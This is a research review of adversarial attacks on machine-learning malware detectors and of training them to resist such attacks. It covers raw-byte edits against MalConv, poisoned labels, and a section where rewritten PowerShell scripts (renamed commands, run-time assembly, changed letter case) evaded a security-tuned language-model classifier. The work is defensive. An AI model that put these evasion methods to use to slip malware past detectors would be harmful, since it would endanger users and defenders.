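A Windows program is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Some bytes encode instructions for the processor, and others hold text, images or information about the file. Many malware detectors rely on features that experts have chosen, such as the libraries a program imports. A raw-byte network instead takes only the byte sequence as input and learns useful patterns from it.

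MalConv, a widely used design, reads up to two megabytes of a file. It first replaces each byte with a learned list of eight numbers, called an embedding, because numerically close bytes can have unrelated meanings. On common PC processors, for example, bytes 143 and 144 encode unrelated instructions. Later layers detect patterns among neighbouring bytes and combine them into one score, without running the program. The detector flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold. Commercial products combine this kind of check with others, such as monitoring what a program does, so they may still catch a file that evades the network.

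Gradients show which changes to the embeddings would raise the detector's loss, but the resulting numbers usually match no real byte, and a byte chosen this way could break the program. Attackers therefore start from edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda\max_{x'\in P(x)}L(f(x',\theta),y)+(1-\lambda)\,L(f(x,\theta),y)\Big],$$

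where $P(x)$ is the set of working variants of program $x$ that the attacker can make, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to attacked files. $P(x)$ takes the place of the limit $\epsilon$ on pixel changes.

Early research avoided much of this difficulty by attacking classifiers that read lists of features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues got up to 85% of malicious Android apps past a neural network by adding harmless features. Retraining on such examples helped most of their networks, though the result depended noticeably on the settings.

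Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, used two detectors, MalConv and AvastNet, on whole programs. Their test accuracies were 98.5% and 98.6%. In a collection of 278,316 files, the researchers labelled a program as malware if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. Leaving out the doubtful files probably makes both accuracies higher than they would be in use.

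The three types of attack studied here are all white-box and use the detector's gradients to choose among the possible edits. Code rearrangement moves blocks of instructions around the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. Instruction replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Byte addition appends bytes that the program never executes.

For each trained model, Lucas and colleagues attacked the same 100 malicious programs, all of which the original MalConv had caught with high confidence. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold at which the model flags 0.1% of harmless files. They recalculated this threshold for every model, so a model could not look robust merely by flagging more files. Against the original MalConv, rearrangement succeeded 90% of the time, replacement 26% and byte addition 84%. (The figures for rearrangement and byte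 addition are averages over attacks that could enlarge the file by 1%, 3% or 5%.)

### Random edits and guided edits

Developers of image classifiers routinely train on randomly cropped or rotated pictures. The equivalent for malware is to apply the attackers' edits at random, without checking whether they mislead the detector. Lucas and colleagues tried this for all three types of attack, and it barely helped.

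Training on randomly rearranged programs lowered the success rate of guided rearrangement attacks from 90% to 78%, while training on guided rearrangements with the same number of passes through each program lowered it to 13%. Training on randomly added bytes lowered the success rate of byte-addition attacks from 84% to 79%, while training on guided additions lowered it to 30%. Training on random instruction replacements left the success rate of instruction-replacement attacks unchanged at 26%.

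Goodfellow and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a digit classifier on random noise. Random edits don't save much computing time either. Guided rearrangement and byte addition took at most 20% longer than the random versions, and an optimised version of guided replacement was nearly four times faster than random replacement.

### Training on weaker versions of the attacks

In the tests, rearrangement and replacement could make up to 200 passes through a program, searching for useful edits each time. Training on attacks that strong would have taken years, so Lucas and colleagues limited the training attacks to one, three, five or ten passes.

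Training on weak versions of the attacks was enough to make the full attacks much less successful. One pass of rearrangement per training example lowered the full rearrangement attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, and ten passes lowered it to 9%. The best settings lowered the success rate of rearrangement to 5%, of replacement from 26% to 6%, and of byte addition from 84% to 30%. These lowest rates probably overstate the benefit slightly, because the researchers compared dozens of trained models on the same 100 programs and picked the best.

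The table gives attack success after one full pass over the training data. The rows for guided rearrangement and guided replacement are averages over the four pass limits.

| Attack used in training | Success of rearrangement | Success of replacement | Success of byte addition | Unaltered malware detected at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Random rearrangement | 78% | 28% | 80% | 95% |
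| Guided rearrangement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Guided replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
| Guided byte addition | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three guided attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on replacement gives almost no protection against the other two attacks, while training on rearrangement or byte addition gives some against all three. Lucas and colleagues suggest that this is because rearrangement and byte addition both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector. The results for different numbers of passes fit that explanation. Byte addition still succeeded 79% of the time after training on a single pass of rearrangement, which moves the code but does little to optimise the filler, and 55% of the time after training on ten passes.

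Training on all three attacks at once gave nearly the best protection available against each. Rearrangement succeeded nine points more often than it did against the best specialised model, and replacement seven points more often, but byte addition succeeded nine points less often. The trade-off is small, though one also appeared in the CIFAR-10 networks trained on several attacks.

The combined model also faced attacks from a tool that makes kinds of edit it had not been trained on, such as renaming parts of the file. It caught 49% of the altered programs, compared with 23% for the original MalConv. Some of the programs it missed may not have been working malware, since five of the tool's seven kinds of edit occasionally broke the file.

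### What the protection costs

A detector that scans every file on a computer needs a very low false positive rate, so the last column of the table matters. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, training on all three attacks lowered detection of unaltered malware from 96.1% to 91.2%, which means the detector would miss 88 of every 1,000 such files instead of 39. On these figures, the training is worthwhile only if more than about one malicious file in sixteen has been disguised by rearrangement.

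Training on stronger attacks can make a detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on byte additions of up to 5% of the file size, detection of unaltered malware fell to 17%, and byte-addition attacks evaded the detector 94% of the time. Most of those evasions probably needed no attack, since the detector already missed most unaltered malware. Training on additions of 1% worked far better, even against attackers who added 5%.

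Stopping early was also a mistake, unlike with many image classifiers. Less than a fifth of the way through the training pass on rearrangement, the attack's success rate had already dropped to 21%, but the detector caught only 89.8% of unaltered malware. That detection rate recovered to 94.8% by the end of the pass.

The computing bill was large. Instruction replacement had taken an average of 4,424 seconds per program in earlier work. One pass over the data needs 55,000 batches with four attacked programs each, so making them one after another would have taken

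$$4{,}424\times4\times55{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 31\ \text{years}.$$

Capping the attack at five passes and fixing slow code cut the average time to 132 seconds. Lucas and colleagues then spread the work over more than 140 worker processes on thirteen servers, with each process attacking a recent copy of the model. One pass over the training data took between one and ten days.

### Training on files that don't run

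Much of that time went into keeping the altered programs functional. The detector never runs a file, so training examples might not need to work. Lucas and colleagues had tried a shortcut that overwrote the most influential bytes with misleading values, even if this broke the program. Training on these files gave some protection against all three attacks but lowered detection of unaltered malware to 86%.

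A year later, Lucas, Lin and colleagues, much of the same group, made the shortcut work in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). Their method, GreedyBlock, overwrites one to five continuous blocks instead of scattered bytes, which looks more like a real attack. It alters one file per batch instead of half the batch, so the detector still trains on mostly intact programs. It also switches off random parts of the input and the network during training, to make the detector less likely to rely on a few bytes.

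The group tested its MalConv models against seven attacks: replacement, plus rearrangement and byte addition at three sizes each.

| Training of MalConv | Success of the most effective attack | Unaltered malware detected at 0.1% false positives | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 96% | Not given |
| All three guided attacks | 33% | 91% | About 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | About 11 days |

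The new method is better on every measure, and the loss of ordinary detection has almost disappeared. On AvastNet, the most effective attack succeeded 12% of the time against the best new model. The older AvastNet models had almost no defence against byte addition, but they had not been trained on it, so that comparison favours the new method. The "hours" in the title apply only to the quickest models. The most robust one took almost eleven days, though on a single server.

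The 17% evasion rate looks better than it is for two reasons. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions of the model and chose the best one using the same 100 programs on which they report its results. They also measured each attack separately, so the model may detect fewer than 83% of the programs when an attacker can try all seven attacks on each one.

Finding the best of the 375 models took several months of attacks, and the 2024 paper describes a way to shorten the search. A simple regression predicts each model's robustness from quick measurements, including how often the byte-addition attack succeeds. Using it, the group could have found an equally robust model by attacking 69 models instead of 375.

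The 2024 results change how to interpret the earlier comparison between random and guided edits. Training on randomly edited programs, which still worked, helped the detector little, while training on GreedyBlock's files helped it a great deal even though they were broken. For these attacks, then, altering bytes in ways that misled the current model mattered more than keeping the program working. This may not hold for detectors that use extracted features. All the files in the collection date from 2020, so these figures don't measure the effect of concept drift.

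### When the attacker searches again

XDA, a related neural network, failed a test that was never run on these malware detectors. It marks where each function (a self-contained piece of code) begins and ends in a program's raw bytes. Analysts need these boundaries before they can study a program without its source code. If XDA misses a function, later analysis may overlook what that function does.

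Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, attacked XDA by placing short byte sequences near functions, where the program would never execute them. Without using gradients, they collected sequences that XDA tended to get wrong and inserted them into other programs. XDA's F1 score on the attacked files was 0.198. F1 combines the share of reported boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries that are reported, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

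After retraining on files that contained such sequences, XDA scored 0.938 on attacked files, but its score on a set of ordinary programs fell from 0.924 to 0.810. IDA Pro, a conventional commercial tool that the attack hardly affected, averaged 0.880 on the same kind of programs. As a control, Bundt and colleagues retrained XDA on files with plain padding in place of the misleading bytes. This raised the score on attacked files only to 0.338, so here too most of the improvement came from training on the misleading content.

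They then repeated the search against the retrained model. New sequences of the same length lowered its score to 0.488, and sequences of two other lengths lowered it to 0.427 and 0.430. The retrained model still did better than the original, but it had lost more than half of its apparent gain.

Retraining held up much worse here than adversarial training did for MalConv, likely in part because the attacked files were a fixed batch. XDA could learn to ignore the sequences it had seen, whereas MalConv was trained on a continuing supply of new examples aimed at its current weaknesses. The batch was also small, with about 75 attacked files among some 7,200. The result is good evidence against adversarial retraining on a small set of known attacks, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general.

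### Attacked files with the wrong label

Retraining also depends on correct labels, which are hard to guarantee for files made to look harmless. Developers often label new files with the help of existing detectors. If malware fools the detector used to label it, it enters the training set as a harmless file, and the next model learns the same mistake.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five attack tools to make 44,347 altered programs sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type, such as spyware. They then trained classifiers with different amounts of these programs and different shares of wrong labels to measure how much damage this can do. The classifiers were decision-tree models that use extracted features, such as file size and imported functions, instead of raw bytes.

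The classifier for the family collection missed 26.1% of the altered programs in the test set when its training data contained none. Adding correctly labelled altered programs lowered that rate, and in most cases so did adding a batch with 10% of its labels wrong. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, the rate rose above 26.1%. When altered programs labelled as harmless made up only 0.5% of the training data, the classifier missed 92.8% of the altered programs in the test set, and larger amounts generally raised the rate further.

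Ordinary testing on unaltered files would not have revealed the problem, because the F1 score was 0.996 both before and after the mislabelled programs were added. To detect it, a developer would have to test separately on altered programs with trustworthy labels.

The size of the effect may be specific to this collection. The family classifier was trained on a narrow range of malware and caught only 27.5% of the malware in the collection sorted by type. The classifier trained on that more varied collection began with a much higher miss rate, 72.9%, and tolerated more wrong labels. It still improved when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

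There is also some doubt about what the classifiers learned from the correctly labelled programs. The same tools made the altered programs for training and testing, and such tools tend to leave recognisable traces. A classifier could lower its miss rate by learning those traces, but that would help little against a new tool. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered programs still ran, so some may not have been usable malware.

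### A script classifier that passed the standard test

More training on security data doesn't necessarily make a classifier harder to evade. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared how well Llama 3.1, a general language model, and Foundation-Sec, a version further trained for cybersecurity, identified malicious scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language. On a matched set of scripts, Foundation-Sec scored 100% and Llama 3.1 scored 95.3%. The perfect score may partly reflect selection, since the study's main set kept only scripts that were classified correctly to begin with.

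Fetterman then took malicious scripts that the classifier had caught and rewrote them without changing what they did. Some rewrites used a different name for a command or called it indirectly, others assembled the command while the script ran, and others changed only capitalization.

| Kind of rewrite | Missed by the specialised model | Missed by the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct substitution | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
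| Command assembled at run time | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changed letter case | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

The 19 misses came from a few techniques, several of which worked on all four scripts tried. The groups are too small to show how often real attackers would succeed, and Fetterman treats them as leads for further testing. But the misses show that the specialised model had become sensitive to the exact form of certain commands, which its accuracy on ordinary scripts did not reveal.

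Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. When Fetterman told the model to judge a script's overall purpose, it caught the renamed command it had missed before but began to miss other rewrites. On one group of 43 scripts with changed letter case, its misses rose from 5 to 12.

Fetterman proposes a check that needs no rewritten scripts. The tester blanks out a suspicious command inside each model and sees whether the model becomes more or less confident that the script is malicious. Blanking out one download command made the general model less confident, as expected, but made the specialised model more confident, and that command was one of the weak points. The check did not single out the other command behind many of the misses, so it can suggest where to test first but can't replace testing with rewritten scripts.

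## Realistic and unrealistic training samples for malware, botnet and text classifiers

Lucas and colleagues' most robust MalConv detectors were trained on files that no longer ran. Training samples are even easier to make for detectors that use extracted features instead of raw bytes, because a developer can change the feature values without changing a program. Researchers disagree about whether training on such samples protects against attackers, who have to change the program itself.

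### From a program to its features and back

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects (apps, documents, network traffic) the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ and the set of their numerical descriptions the feature space $\mathcal{X}$. A feature mapping $\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X}$ turns each object into its features. An attack such as PGD finds a change $\delta$ for which the classifier mislabels $\varphi(z)+\delta$. To use it, the attacker needs a working program $z'$ with $\varphi(z')=\varphi(z)+\delta$, and there may be none. For example, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, note that an attack on the features of a PDF can add an object while reducing the file size, but adding an object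 to a real PDF makes the file larger.

An attacker can instead edit the program and accept whatever features result. Pierazzi and colleagues did this by taking code from harmless Android apps and inserting it into malicious ones. Each piece of code adds the harmless-looking feature the attacker wanted, along with others it happens to contain, which the researchers call side-effect features. The edits must meet four constraints: software can make them automatically, the malicious behaviour survives, the app looks plausible to an analyst, and clean-up steps such as deleting unused code don't undo the attack. To meet the last constraint, the attack places the inserted code behind conditions that are always false but hard to recognise as false without running the app.

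Every malicious app that the tool managed to rebuild got past DREBIN, a well-known Android detector. The attack also defeated Sec-SVM, a variant designed to make attackers change more features. Sec-SVM did force more changes, but the finished apps looked hardly more unusual than those built to evade DREBIN. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. That is little time for an attacker who needs one working app, but it adds up for a developer, who may need thousands of examples in every round of training.

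### Botnets, text and Windows malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested in three domains whether unrealistic samples, which are faster to generate, could replace realistic ones in hardening models against realistic attacks. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. In the main comparison, each hardening method produced the same number of examples, and the researchers then ran realistic attacks on the hardened models.

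The first set of classifiers detect network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes related traffic statistics together so that, for example, the number of bytes stays consistent with the number of packets. PGD ignores these relationships, and none of its examples satisfied them.

For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces influential words with synonyms, such as "poorly" with "faintly" in "poorly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which alters single characters. A spelling checker filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's.

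The malware detector was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used 24,222 features of Windows programs. AIMED, the realistic attack, edits the program file, runs it in an isolated test machine to check that it still works, and keeps the most promising variants. AIMED took 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds.

The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

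| Data (realistic attack) | No hardening | Hardened on cheap samples | Hardened on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet (FENCE) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet (FENCE) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet (FENCE) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (TextFooler) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets (TextFooler) | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics (TextFooler) | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
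| Windows malware (AIMED) | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

PGD samples, which take little compute to generate, gave full protection in the botnet tests and did less harm to ordinary detection than FENCE samples. On Virut, the area under the ROC curve (1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.80 to 0.79 after PGD training and to 0.72 after FENCE training. But only the Neris detector had no resistance to the attack before adversarial training, and the Rbot detector, with an area of 0.64, performed poorly even without an attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues also don't report false positive rates, so the hardened detectors may have gained some of their resistance by flagging more traffic.

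Training text classifiers on examples with altered characters (DeepWordBug) gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that training on synonym substitutions (TextFooler) did. TextFooler training also helped against PWWS, a synonym attack not used in training, with gains of 13 to 27 points compared with 7 to 10 for DeepWordBug. Even with four times as many examples, DeepWordBug training never matched TextFooler training.

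For Windows malware, training on samples that took less compute to generate barely changed accuracy under attack. Besides PGD, Dyrmishi and colleagues tried a genetic search called MoEvA2, with and without rules about which combinations of feature values are valid. Both versions slightly lowered accuracy under attack, and the version with rules took 36 seconds per example, which wasn't much faster than AIMED. Raising the number of samples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference with any of these attacks.

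### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the attacks move an input. One measure is the cosine similarity between the changes made by the cheap and the realistic attack, which is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other, which they call aggressiveness, is

$$\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})},$$

where $D$ is distance, $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version of input $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means that the attack moves the input as far as its nearest neighbour in that class.

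In the malware test, the average cosine similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and aggressiveness was 0.02 for PGD and 42 for AIMED. Training on PGD samples therefore covered a tiny region, largely in the wrong direction. In the botnet tests, cosine similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97. On Neris, both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic.

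This explains the malware result better than it explains the difference between botnets and text. The cosine similarity between DeepWordBug and TextFooler was 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured, and the two attacks were nearly equally aggressive. By these measures they were at least as similar as PGD and FENCE, since FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD on two of the three botnets. Yet DeepWordBug gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more widely scattered, so DeepWordBug's character edits left much of the vulnerable region uncovered. That is plausible, but it adds another factor to explain a comparison of only three domains.

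The training methods also differed, since the botnet networks had adversarial training and the random forest had only adversarial retraining. A random forest has no gradients, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network, whereas AIMED searched for errors in the forest itself. Some of PGD's failure on malware may be due to the use of a separate network rather than to unrealistic samples.

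### Altered domain names

A test on domain names gives a cleaner comparison. Some malware generates many domain names by algorithm and contacts its operators through one of them, so that defenders can't block a fixed address. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for attacking many kinds of classifiers, tests a small neural network that recognises these names from 20 numerical features. The attack could add, delete or replace up to three characters but left endings such as ".com" unchanged.

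| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| On altered features (PGD) | 82% | 29% |
| On altered names | 92% | 45% |

Training the classifier on altered features raised its accuracy under attack by ten points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary names by ten, while training it on altered names raised accuracy under attack by 26 points with no measurable loss on ordinary names.

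Another experiment by Eykholt and colleagues suggests why. They had PGD choose target feature values, then searched for character edits that would move a real name towards them. The most thorough search fooled the classifier on 56% of names and took 23 seconds per name. When the same search aimed directly at making the classifier err, it succeeded on 85% and took 0.4 seconds per name. They think some of PGD's targets were impossible to reach with real names, so a network trained on those targets is partly learning to handle inputs it will never receive.

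The 45% comes from attacks made with the same toolkit that produced the training names, so it doesn't show how well the network would do against names edited in a different way.

### Hardening an antivirus component

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model classifies a program from a report of what the program does in an isolated machine, such as the files it writes, the registry keys it reads and the commands it runs. An attacker can change much of this report by making the malware open additional files or use different file names.

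The researchers listed the changes a program could make without losing its function. It can add entries of any kind to the report and replace most of them, but it can't replace calls to Windows functions or remove anything. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, chose the kind of change, the part of the report to alter, and the text to insert. After each of 15 rounds of attacks, the researchers retrained the model on the original and altered reports. They then tested the hardened model by training a new agent from scratch against it and using programs held out from training.

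| Training of the malware detector | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes chosen by the agent | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

These limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries and the attack often needed as few as ten changes to fool the original model. Training a new agent is also a stronger test than reusing old examples.

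However, the new agent could make only the kinds of change the model had trained against, so the result applies only to that well-defined set of edits. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a model resists such edits with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability $1-p$. A trained agent may do worse than the best possible one, so the measured robustness is still an upper bound on the true robustness.

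The agent changed reports instead of programs. Changing the reports took 45 hours, while making every change in a program and rerunning it would have taken about seven years, so the researchers checked on only a few real programs that such changes were possible. The training samples were edited feature data, like the quickly made samples in the other studies, but the edits followed rules about what a program can do.

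### Features that the malware needs

Tong and colleagues applied a simpler rule to PDF malware. They define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. In many malicious PDFs, for example, a path through the file's structure leads to the script that launches the attack, and removing that path disables the malware. A classifier may also benefit from checking whether the file names an author, but the attacker can change that freely.

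Their feature-space attack starts from a malicious file's features $x_M$ and solves

$$\min_x\; f(x)+\lambda\|x-x_M\|^2\quad\text{subject to } x_i=x_{M,i}\ \text{for every } i\in S,$$

where $f$ is the classifier's maliciousness score, $\lambda$ sets the price of each change and $S$ is the set of conserved features. Without the constraint, the attack may "evade" by deleting the very thing that makes the file dangerous. The set is small, with 8 of 6,087 features for a detector called SL2013 and 7 of 961 for its successor, Hidost.

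The test attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a real PDF and runs each version to check that it is still malicious. Each figure is the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on altered features | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
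| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |

SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure, while PDFRate uses its content and metadata. Easily generated samples were enough for PDFRate. For SL2013 and Hidost, holding a few features constant closed most or all of the gap to retraining on EvadeML and reduced the loss of ordinary detection at low false positive rates. A detector using only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted EvadeML completely, but it raised too many false alarms or missed too much ordinary malware to be practical.

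The ranking changed when Tong and colleagues tested attacks that none of the detectors had trained on. Against MalGAN, which uses a generative network to add harmless features, most detectors retrained on EvadeML scored 0%, while those retrained with conserved features fixed scored 100%. MalGAN's output was never turned into PDFs, so this test may favour detectors that trained on feature changes. But an attack on real files, which disguised important keywords by writing them in a numerical code, gave a similar result. The EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate was about 30% robust to this attack, and the feature-trained version was 100% robust. A variant of PDFRate trained with conserved features fixed was 98% robust, even though the attack hid those features from the detector.

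### What Rubik varied

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier studies disagreed because each had tested only one or two combinations of data, features and model. Their framework, Rubik, varies these systematically. For Android malware, they used two collections of apps, three classifiers (a linear model, a decision tree and a deep neural network) and two feature sets. One feature set has 10,000 mostly empty entries per app, and the other, RAMDA, has 379 denser ones. They also varied which attack they used in training, its size, and the share of malware samples attacked.

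Bostani and colleagues trained classifiers on two unrealistic attacks, PGD and JSMA, and two realistic ones, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. JSMA's examples fool the model with less confidence than PGD's. PK-Greedy, from Pierazzi and colleagues, is a white-box attack, and EvadeDroid is a black-box one. The tests also used these two realistic attacks. The team trained more than 1,000 models over six months. Covering every combination would have required 26,880 models.

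The effect of adversarial training depended heavily on the type of classifier. With PGD training at the largest of the regular limits, the linear model's F1 score on unaltered apps fell from 86.1% to 72.6%, while deep networks lost almost nothing. The share of attacked samples determined the trade-off between robustness and ordinary detection, and a high share hurt linear models most. Training was more effective with compact feature sets. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid gained 31.7 points against PK-Greedy with the 379-feature set, but only 0.5 with the 10,000-feature set.

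They also find that robustness depends on whether training changes the same features as the later attack, not on how smooth the boundary between classes is. The evidence that smoothness does not matter is thin. It rests partly on a decision tree whose accuracy under attack fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the training limit rose from 50 to 55 changes, while the boundary's roughness hardly changed. Accuracy was back at 49.2% with a limit of 60, so the drop looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the limit.

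Bostani and colleagues also identify four mistakes in how researchers evaluate hardened detectors. The most important for comparing studies is to report accuracy under attack without allowing for how robust the undefended model already was. They propose measuring the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=100\times\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v},$$

where $R_h$ and $R_v$ are the percentages that the hardened and undefended models get right under the same attack. Applied to the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, this reverses one impression. Realistic training gained 32 points on offensive tweets and only 19 on Windows malware, but those are 36% and 80% of what was available.

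An attacker with limited knowledge of the model can be more dangerous than one with full knowledge. Most deep networks hardened with PGD did worse against EvadeDroid than against PK-Greedy, which uses more knowledge of the model, because the two attacks can make different changes to an app. An attack can also be unrealistic even if it preserves a program's function. Grosse and colleagues' early Android attack added entries to an app's list of declared permissions and components, and a defender could strip out the unused ones before classification.

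The last mistake, in their view, is relying on repeated runs to get dependable results in very large studies. They recommend fixing the random seed, which makes an experiment reproducible. But results from a single seed aren't enough to tell whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, as with the decision tree.

### Where the studies conflict

Bostani and colleagues dispute a conclusion they draw from the work of Dyrmishi and colleagues, that realistic samples make malware detectors more robust than unrealistic ones do. With the larger feature set, a deep network trained on realistic PK-Greedy samples gained 63.6 points against PK-Greedy but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. Training on unrealistic JSMA samples gained 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 against EvadeDroid. With RAMDA, however, training on EvadeDroid samples protected deep networks well against both attacks, so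 training on realistic samples sometimes protects against an attack not used in training.

Rubik also reports that deep networks often benefit from more unrealistic samples, contrary to Dyrmishi and colleagues and the raw-byte study by Lucas and colleagues. The experiments differ enough that both results could hold. Dyrmishi and colleagues enlarged a fixed batch of samples for a random forest, while Rubik raised the share of samples attacked throughout training. More samples can help if they change features in roughly the same direction as realistic attacks, which PGD's samples for the random forest mostly didn't.

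A third dispute is whether training on unrealistic samples harms ordinary detection. Detection fell when Lucas and colleagues trained on broken files, but deep networks in Rubik kept their F1 scores after unrealistic training, and the later GreedyBlock method for raw bytes also avoided the loss. Linear models did lose F1. With RAMDA, PGD training cut the linear model's score from 71.3% to 51.8%, while PK-Greedy training left it at 70.9%.

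Much of the evidence for realistic samples comes from testing a model on the same attack or set of edits it was trained on. This applies to AIMED, the domain names and the antivirus component. When Tong and colleagues or Bostani and colleagues tested against another realistic attack, the advantage often disappeared, so part of it came from fitting one specific attack. But TextFooler training helped against PWWS, and in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger (2022) found that retraining Android classifiers on one real attack may help against others, while retraining on feature changes did little or nothing against real attacks.

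The case for easily generated samples also has a weakness, because Rubik limited its test attacks to the same number of feature changes as its training attacks, and a real attacker can make more. Pierazzi and colleagues had already shown that forcing an attacker to change more features may barely slow the attack. Rubik's gains could therefore shrink against an attacker who inserts more code.

On this evidence, a training sample doesn't need to be a working program, but it should resemble what a working attack could produce. The antivirus study and the PDF detectors with conserved features both achieved this by restricting how features could be edited. Valid feature values alone aren't enough. MoEvA2 followed its rules but still failed because it changed too few kinds of feature, and changed them too little.

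Testing needs far fewer examples than training. At 45 seconds each, AIMED can produce a thousand working programs in about half a day. A developer who trains on samples that are quicker to generate can therefore still test on working programs, preferably from more than one attack tool.

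## Malware detectors that must keep up with new malware

Lucas and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on files from a single year, but a detector in use must classify programs written after its training ended. Criminals revise old malware and create new families (groups of programs that share code), and legitimate software changes too. These changes, called concept drift, can increase both false alarms and missed malware.

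### Measured declines

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3.2 million files, with the same number from each of 64 weeks. Each file is dated by when it first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A decision-tree classifier trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94.5% of the malware from the last 12 at a 1% false positive rate, so changes in malware over those 12 weeks had little effect on detection.

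The classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.997 on the full test set. It fell to 0.90 on 2,709 files from families that were missing from the training data, and to 0.57 on a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first but at least five flagged a month or more later.

Those figures exaggerate the gap because half of the files in the full test set are malicious, compared with only 1% or 2% in the other two tests. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on that share, and it fell from 0.997 to 0.954 on the challenge set. This means the chance that a malicious file scores lower than a harmless one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, so the drop reflects how hard some malware is to recognise at any age, not the effect of time.

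Longer periods show clearer declines. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a classifier using an earlier version of the EMBER features fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a classifier on three months of BODMAS, an older collection of dated Windows files, and tested it on each later month. The area under the ROC curve showed little sign of drift, never dropping below 0.9986, but a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate produced rates of 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. New families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the classifier caught 70% to 96% of them, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. Monthly retraining raised detection in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%.

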